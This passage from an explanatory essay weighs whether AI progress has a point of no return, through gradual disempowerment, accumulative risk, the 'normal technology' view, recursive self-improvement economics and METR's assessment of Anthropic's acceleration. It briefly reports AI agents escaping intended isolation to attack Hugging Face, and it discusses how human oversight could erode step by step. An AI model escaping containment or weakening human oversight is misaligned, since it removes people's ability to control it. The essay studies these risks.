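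Grace also points out that people build fire alarms, and she suggests building one for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, persuading some authority to endorse them, and agreeing what each party will do when an AI system reaches one. If governments had agreed in 2025 to halt a developer's training for a month whenever its AI system broke into an outside company, the Hugging Face attack would have triggered the halt, whatever anyone thought it implied about AGI. Yudkowsky doubts that a society that ignores early signs will respond well to later ones. Such a rule would require less judgement in a crisis, but governments would have to agree to it while they were still arguing about whether there was any danger.

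## The views that there is no single threshold

An alarm tied to a benchmark, like the one Grace suggests, is useful only if reaching the benchmark changes something. Two groups of writers doubt that any single level of AI ability matters that much. One group warns of gradual disempowerment, in which people permanently lose control of their societies through many small changes, none of which looks like the moment of loss. The other regards AI as a normal technology that will spread over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in charge.

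### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through votes, strikes and boycotts. A larger reason, it argues, is that none of these systems can run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas survive only if people pass them on. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

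In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. If AI replaces their labour, they lose their main source of income, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

Households can lose their share of the economy without becoming poor. If they account for 70 per cent of spending, and their spending doubles while the economy grows tenfold, their share falls to 14 per cent. Most of the economy would then serve other buyers, such as companies building data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people can't afford necessities. Owning shares in AI companies might protect people for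 a while, but England's landed aristocracy also entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Culture depends on people in a different way. Ideas that ruin the communities that hold them have tended to disappear with them, which limits the harm those ideas can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage. It spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

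### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Most governments rely on taxes, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them willing to pay. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this reliance helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. They contrast such countries with "rentier states", which live on outside income such as oil revenue. A government that hardly taxes its people can ignore most of them and use its outside income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

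Automation could put an ordinary government in a similar position. Suppose it raises $800 billion a year from households and $200 billion from companies. After AI takes over most work, it raises $200 billion from households and $1,800 billion from companies. A strike that cut household tax payments by a tenth would have cost the government 8 per cent of its revenue before automation, but would cost it only 1 per cent afterwards. The government would have twice as much revenue and much less to fear from an angry workforce.

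People without wages would need support, and the government could easily afford to pay everyone an income from taxes on AI profits. This would solve the immediate problem, but it would also make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. A government that disliked how a region voted could threaten to cut payments to it, and the region would have little leverage to resist.

People could still revolt. Rulers have always had to avoid provoking their soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the risk of refusal, and might let a government break up protests before they grew. Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting laws, which might become too complex for most people to follow. Voters would still choose who governed, but a government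 that ignored them would face fewer and fewer consequences.

Economic and cultural changes would push the same way. Companies that profit from automation would lobby for it and advertise it, much as the tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. A country that held back might fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. This account doesn't require any AI system to plot against anyone. People may have a sensible reason at each step for handing over a little more.

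The comparison with oil states supports only part of the argument. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still a stable democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it struck oil in the late 1960s. Other countries with strong institutions might also keep them after their governments stopped relying on taxes on wages. But Norway still taxes wages and needs people to staff its army, courts and oil platforms. Every government so far has depended on its people for taxes, work or both, so neither Norway nor the autocratic oil states can show what would happen if that dependence ended.

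### Whether people would notice and vote for a correction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters who were losing influence over several decades might not see the need to stop it in time, even with many elections in which to act. The economy would probably be booming, with less crime and better public services. In a simple model they adapt from earlier economic work, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. People who judged the change by their pay would have no reason to object until late in the process.

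If voters did object, they could demand rules that require people, rather than AI, to make important decisions, but such rules would sacrifice some of the wealth AI could produce. The more wealth they sacrifice, the harder companies will try to evade them. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least say.

A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they learn about the government. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes the state more vulnerable to whoever can manipulate voters.

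These are good reasons to think a correction would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail. Voters have accepted economic costs before, for instance to limit working hours and pollution. The claim that the loss would be permanent rests mainly on the later steps. People who have lost their wages can still vote out a government, but they may be unable to remove one that controls an automated police force and no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

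They want researchers to track how much influence people still have. Possible measures include the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. They also leave open whether there are tipping points beyond which human influence would be "critically compromised". Their argument is therefore compatible with thresholds in particular parts of society. They deny only that the loss of influence requires a single advance in AI. Different people would also lose influence at different times, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's definition of a point of no return. For example, translators might lose the power to strike years before electricians.

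### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) divides the risks of human extinction or unrecoverable decline into decisive and accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe develops gradually but still ends in a visible disaster. Smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

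A power grid shows how the same trigger can be harmless at one time and ruinous at another. Suppose ten lines each carry 80 units and have a limit of 100. If one fails, the other nine share its load and carry about 89 units each, which is within their limit. If demand has gradually risen to 92 units a line, the same failure leaves the others with about 102 each, and they all shut down. No single increase in demand caused the blackout, and the line that failed might have failed at any time.

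Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 that has used up its spare capacity in this way. Fake videos and automated propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments monitor almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could probably survive any one of these problems, but together they leave it unable to absorb another shock.

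On this account, people would do better to measure how much more strain society could take than to watch for the trigger. They could also reduce the strain, since Kasirzadeh's diagram includes temporary recoveries. A fragile society is therefore much like one in Stix and colleagues' "state of vulnerability", which a society can still leave.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. The assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh. Advanced AI needs chip factories, reliable electricity and huge investments, and a society with failing power grids and collapsing markets might not be able to supply them. Such a breakdown could slow AI before the damage became permanent. The assumption is more plausible in Kulveit and colleagues' account, where the economy keeps growing.

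### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but they don't expect people to lose control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, calls AI "normal" in the sense that it is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

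They separate inventing AI methods from developing products and from people deciding to use those products, because each happens at its own speed. Narayanan described four stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. The examples below come from the keynote and from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software engineering |
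|---|---|---|
| Invention | principles of electromagnetism | large language models |
| Products | electrical appliances | coding agents |
| Early adoption | electric generators replace steam engines in factories | individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | factories reorganise around the assembly line | perhaps software tailored to each person or team |

Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric generators but left the rest of the building as it was, and they gained little. The large gains came when they realised that they could send power wherever they needed it and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. That took forty years and required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades too, and says it has barely begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early.

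Some of the delay comes from what AI systems still have to learn. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that a system will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. A travel-booking agent, for example, may need to deal with real airlines and cancelled flights before anyone trusts it with a credit card. Cotra asks whether better models might transfer what they learn where data is plentiful to fields where it is hard to collect. If they could, this part of the delay would shrink, though companies would still have to reorganise and legislators would still have to change the law.

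### Why AGI would not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter in May 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion would be unmistakable and the weapon changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property. They think that if a company announced it had built AGI, by any definition, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

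Part of the difficulty is that a laboratory cannot test for the kind of AGI that would matter most. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Meeting that definition therefore depends on laws and institutions as well as on the system, and people could tell that a system had met it only after it had spread through the economy.

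Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a point of no return by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power is the ability to change the surrounding world. A model might be capable of running a chemical plant, but it has no power over the plant until somebody connects it to the controls. Because people decide how much power to grant, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that control becomes impossible at some level of capability. They expect companies to have strong business reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons.

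Their main policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. A resilient hospital, for example, can keep treating patients when its computers fail, whether the cause is an AI system, a criminal or a flood. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal, whereas society can build resilience without settling that question first.

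It would also help with accumulative risk, where the danger comes from a lack of spare capacity. It would help less with gradual disempowerment, because the hospitals, tax offices and police forces in that scenario work well and would recover quickly from a failure. The danger there is that they would no longer need to respond to the people they serve.

### Their response to the progress of 2026

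The normal-technology view is about how quickly better AI models change the rest of the world, and it does not depend on the models improving slowly. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and interest in the essay grew, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that readers won over by that disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same reasoning, the impressive models of 2026 do not refute it.

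Their 2026 essays make a firm prediction about jobs and a more cautious claim about research. *At a glance*, the newsletter's guide to its main essays, lists a June essay on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't", and an August essay on why AI agents "can't yet" do open-ended AI research. In September, Narayanan wrote that many companies had come close to having AI write all their code, which a year earlier many people had hoped or feared would make software engineers obsolete. The companies still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were any better off.

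In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan also said the framework was a correct way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He and his co-author had already acknowledged in May 2025 that they might be wrong about self-improvement, and had called for early warning systems. Narayanan added in the keynote that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

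### When the laboratory is its own customer

The hardest case for this view is an AI company that uses its own systems to do AI research. It can adopt a new model on the day training finishes, without waiting for customers to reorganise or for a legislature to act. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a basic difference between *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, and the normal-technology essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to need constant feedback from use in the outside world.

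Evidence from late 2026 somewhat favours *AI 2027* on this point. By METR's estimate, Anthropic had doubled its pace on well-specified tasks, and it had not needed the wider economy to change first. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attributed the gains instead to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than the capabilities of its models.

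Narayanan addressed internal use in his September note, after Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude leads. He thinks people were too quick to infer an intelligence explosion from the chart. A company can delegate a task without fully automating it, because someone still checks the result. It can also automate many tasks without automating the process that connects them. Even an automated process may produce more papers and experiments without speeding up progress. He expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is hard to describe but essential, and they would therefore set the pace of progress.

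He also doubts that more research output means more progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult the same few models may pursue similar ideas. He admits it is probably too early to tell whether this is happening at AI companies. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more waste and repetition, so progress looks closer to a straight line than an exponential curve.

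Even if the loop does run fast, Narayanan still argues that the obstacles to superintelligence lie outside the laboratory. A company might produce a much better model every month, but hospitals and factories would still take years to use one well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI would not be slow to spread. The history of electricity cannot settle the matter, because advanced AI, unlike electricity, might help people reorganise their factories.

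Slow adoption also protects people only from effects that require adoption. Hugging Face had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents when they attacked it in July. The distinction between capability and power is still useful, but the agents were supposed to be isolated, and the attack showed that a capable system may sometimes gain power its designers meant to withhold.

Narayanan now accepts that control could fail at one point, full recursive self-improvement (RSI). He writes that people don't need to supervise every task as long as they have enough points of contact with the overall process, but that full RSI "is where this balance of agency can break". He thinks regulating it would be better than limiting computing power. This comes close to naming a threshold, although his 2025 essay rejected any critical point for control. The two positions are compatible if the decisive step is a company's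 choice to remove people from the process, because a company could own a system that can run its research alone and still keep people involved.

But a company might make that choice in steps, which would be gradual disempowerment inside a single company. Suppose people approve a hundred decisions in the development of each new model, and the company drops ten of these approvals every time a rival gets ahead. After nine such steps, ten approvals are left, and the people giving them may no longer understand what they are approving.

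### What would tell the two views apart

Both views are consistent with slow adoption and with a booming economy. They differ on how competition affects human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge to lose business to those that don't, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers or regulators to punish careless companies.

A test of these views would come from an industry where AI can already do most of the work and some firms have kept people with real authority over it. If those firms still hold their share of the market several years later, and the AI's decisions change when people overrule them, the evidence favors the normal-technology view. If those firms have shrunk or closed, and the overseers at the survivors approve whatever the AI proposes, Kulveit and colleagues are right about the direction of change. AI research may be the first industry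 to provide such a test. A similar test for governments would come later, when taxes on wages supply little of a state's revenue and voters demand a law that would cost AI companies a lot of money. If the law failed to pass, or passed and had no effect, that would suggest voters had lost their influence, and they might no longer be able to do much about it.

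## Does AI speed up AI research enough for a sharp transition?

AI companies already use AI to improve AI. If each improvement helps enough with the next one, progress keeps speeding up even when a company stops adding staff and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration. In the paper's models, even full automation does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

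### How r sets the pace

The returns to research effort, *r*, have an exact definition. They are the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles once. Software efficiency means how much AI a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. If S is efficiency and R is the total research effort so far, then in suitable units:

S = R^r

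To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Since the total grows by that factor at every step, each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore:

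2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At *r* = 1.2 this comes to 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last. At *r* = 0.7 it comes to 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
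| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 |

A self-sustaining acceleration can be quite gentle. In the first row, the pace of improvement doubles only after software efficiency has doubled six times, to 64 times its starting level, which takes more than two years. The acceleration is much steeper in Chan and colleagues' scenario, where each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, corresponding to an *r* of about 1.7.

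There could still be a burst of progress if *r* is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. This would speed up progress whatever the value of *r*. Suppose it cuts the doubling time from eight months to one, and *r* is 0.7. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, and after seven the doubling time is back to eight months. But those seven would have taken about 20 months instead of 56, which a government might well consider a sharp transition.

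### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimate the returns from history by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. They use the number of researchers in a field as a stand-in for effort. When both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a program of a given standard fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 18 months, *r* would be 18 ÷ 15 = 1.2. Across several areas of machine learning and computer science, they find that efficiency has probably grown faster than effort. That puts *r* above 1, so they think a runaway loop in software alone is plausible.

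Counting only researchers may overstate the returns, because computing power for experiments also grew every year. Suppose that staff doubled every 18 months, computing power doubled every 9 months, and the two contribute equally to research effort. Research effort then doubled every 12 months, and the value of *r* calculated from the same history falls from 1.2 to 12 ÷ 15 = 0.8, which implies that progress will slow down.

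Cunningham and colleagues count both and assume that research effort has roughly tripled each year. They also collected published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the values of *r* below. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last |
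|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | more than 3 times as long |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 15% longer |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | the same |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 8% shorter |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 30% shorter |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row in their calculation. The rows for all stages are arguably more relevant, since a company can gain from any stage, but they differ by a factor of nearly three a year. Since 2024, developers have published little about the computing power used for their models, so outsiders cannot easily narrow the range. On this evidence, *r* could be above or below 1.

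### What could weaken the loop

The formula assumes that research goes twice as fast whenever software becomes twice as efficient. If *r* is above 1, progress can accelerate with a slightly smaller speedup. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before, so research must become at least 78 per cent faster after each doubling for progress to accelerate. Several things could keep the speedup below that.

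One constraint is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Automated researchers would run on the same chips that experiments need. If a company doubled its AI researchers but could not run more experiments, it might gain very little.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make experiments cheaper too, so the same chips can run more of them. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Recent algorithms have brought larger gains in large models than in small ones, which is some evidence that they can't. In the most extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a better algorithm is useless until the developer has enough computing power to exploit it, and progress on fixed hardware eventually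 stops. But developers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds. One attempt to measure how well extra researchers can replace extra experiments was inconclusive.

Training also takes time. If a training run lasts three months, a company can train at most four generations of models in a year, however many researchers it has. Eth and Davidson think that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten the runs. But the more of an efficiency gain a company uses to shorten a run, the less it has left to improve the model.

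Work that only people can do has a similar effect. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes research only 30 per cent faster, because people still choose the experiments and check the results. Even at *r* = 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.78 ÷ 1.3 = 1.37 times as long as the last.

Finally, some improvements have a ceiling. If a program uses its chips at 50 per cent efficiency, that efficiency can at most double. A ceiling on one part of the process can also limit the whole. Suppose that training consists of two steps that cost the same. Even if AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the step that is holding it back. They think AI is likely to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, and less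 with designing new kinds of model.

Data could be another such step. Some researchers attribute most progress in algorithms to better training data. It seems that a developer can benefit from filtering out poor text only once, but AI systems may be able to design new training exercises indefinitely.

### Two calculations that find the loop too weak

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues published their calculation in September 2026. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1:

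returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity, *r*, at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Judging by past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. With *r* at 1, each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so research effort would have to double roughly every 4.5 points. They express this as about 15 per cent more effort per point.

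Nobody has properly measured how much research effort rises with each point of model score, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers began to report that Claude made them four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even if it were right, research effort would have doubled only about every 8 points, or risen 9 per cent per point. The loop would have needed about a 12-fold increase over those 16 points to sustain itself.

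The result is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. If *r* were 2.1, as in the last row of the table above, the requirement would fall to about 7 per cent, and a real fourfold gain would exceed it. An error in the other direction is just as possible, because making engineers four times as productive does not produce four times as much research if the company has the same number of chips for experiments.

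The average over 16 points also hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They mention that OpenAI increased the share of its research computing used for AI coding 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for 2025 models.

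Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of its strength relies on the model of Cunningham and colleagues. To support the estimate, he compares measured progress with the forecasts in *AI 2027*. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that developers need exponentially more resources just to keep up their present pace. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he says he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been.

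The two calculations differ mainly in how much help they attribute to AI. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, AI raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. This is plausible for early 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post written shortly before Mythos was announced, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Making engineers four times as productive could produce a similar figure. If human work accounts for about a third of research effort, as one estimate of salary costs suggests, quadrupling its productivity multiplies total effort by about 1.6 (the cube root of 4).

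Other estimates are higher. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its researchers worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published its report on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

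Outsiders had never had such access. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, METR could see Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, spending on AI agents, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

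The main result is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. Overall, METR thinks the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

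Infobae reports that METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times given in Anthropic's published document on its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and which finished training between July and October. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

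METR then tried to work out the cause. It is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute was not the cause, which counters some of the sceptics who had credited the company's spending. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but calls this figure very uncertain. If it is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 rise from 1 to 1.9. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI has so far contributed more by assisting human researchers than by doing research entirely by itself.

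The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop further progress during the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This is weak evidence by itself, since METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as new information came in and says it is not confident in the conclusion. It matters more in combination with the acceleration, because METR had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on computing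 power made a large acceleration unlikely.

### How far to trust the estimate

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from the full report, which is about 100 pages long. METR was still free to publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of publication in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He agreed with many of the conclusions, defended the deletions by saying the details might show other developers how to go faster, and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His agreement adds little to METR's case, because a company about to sell shares to the public benefits from a reputation for rapid progress.

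Even METR's team did not fully agree. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR may have overestimated the acceleration because the index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates rose again recently or because the index sometimes rises more slowly than the models' practical effects.

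METR's estimate of the speed-up depends partly on its baseline period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. These have improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline period began before Anthropic had released any reasoning models, so part of the increase might come from an invention that people made with little help from AI. The estimate also depends on when the fast period starts. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's index, reports that the same kind of comparison gives a speed-up of 4.28 times if it starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's lower figure is the better guide because it covers a longer period and more models.

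### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

METR's finding is compatible with the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues, because they measured different things. METR measured the speed of progress while Anthropic was adding staff, chips and AI agents. Whether the acceleration is self-sustaining depends on what would happen if the company stopped adding them. METR's figure of 1.9 is consistent with Anthropic's pace settling at twice the old rate from October 2026, falling back as ideas get harder to find, or doubling again.

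The finding does conflict with part of Naam's case. His essay says there are no signs of acceleration, but six weeks later METR found one at Anthropic, partly in models he could not have known about. thezvi points out that anyone looking only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate had not changed.

It also suggests that AI helps more than Naam's figure implies. Suppose, as the AI Futures Project does, that half of ordinary progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power. If computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved 2.8 times as fast to bring the overall rate to 1.9 (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8). If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone made algorithmic progress about 2.4 times as fast. Multiplying research effort by 1.3 to 1.6 would not be enough to do that.

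But even this much help leaves the loop short of the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model, which requires a 12-fold increase in effort over 16 points, and a larger increase for newer AI models that score higher still. The Slack polls give the same number, which is one reason not to dismiss them completely, but METR's doubts about them apply fully here. Naam therefore seems to have underestimated the loop at Anthropic, but he may still be right that it does not yet sustain itself.

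METR's figure may also describe what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves quickly at optimising software and other work that a computer can score, and more slowly at everything else. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. A narrow acceleration could still sustain itself, because the feedback loop needs only the abilities used in AI research. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics with little effect on most of the economy. The acceleration could also broaden suddenly, for instance if narrow systems discovered a way for models to learn from much less data.

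In response to the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. thezvi was less surprised by the doubling than by how many people had not expected it. He recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report.

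Benjamin Todd, another commentator, extrapolated Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads, and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The figures cover less than a year, so they are a weak basis for predicting a date. But the sharpness of the transition depends less on the date than on the value of *r* at that point. If *r* were 0.7, Anthropic would get a burst of progress that faded over a year or two. If it were 1.7, each doubling would take about a quarter less time than the last, until chips, data or new ideas ran short.

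## Can the approach of a threshold be measured?

Nobody can yet say whether *r* is above or below 1, so governments would like some other sign that a threshold is close. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for such signs in their fields. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) describe how ecosystems, financial markets and the climate can reach a tipping point and shift suddenly into a different state. They consider tipping points extremely difficult to predict, but they point to work suggesting that similar warning signs appear in very different systems.

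### Slow recovery as a warning

A system close to a tipping point often takes longer to recover from small shocks. The simplest model of a tipping point shows why:

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the amount of plant life in a lake, and a is a condition that slowly worsens, such as the clarity of the water. While a is positive, x settles at √a, where growth and loss cancel. Now suppose that a small shock moves x away from that level by an amount y. Substituting x = √a + y into the equation gives:

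dy/dt = −2√a × y − y²

When y is small, y² is negligible, so the disturbance fades at the rate 2√a. This rate is 2 when a is 1 and 0.4 when a is 0.04, and it reaches zero when a does. Once a is negative, x has no equilibrium and keeps falling.

| a | Level where x settles | Recovery rate | Time for half of a small shock to fade | Variance of x, compared with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 |
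| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 times |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 5 times |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.47 | 10 times |

The last column assumes that small random shocks keep arriving. When recovery is slow, their effects accumulate, so x swings more widely and each measurement is more like the one before. An observer could notice both changes without knowing the equation or the value of a.

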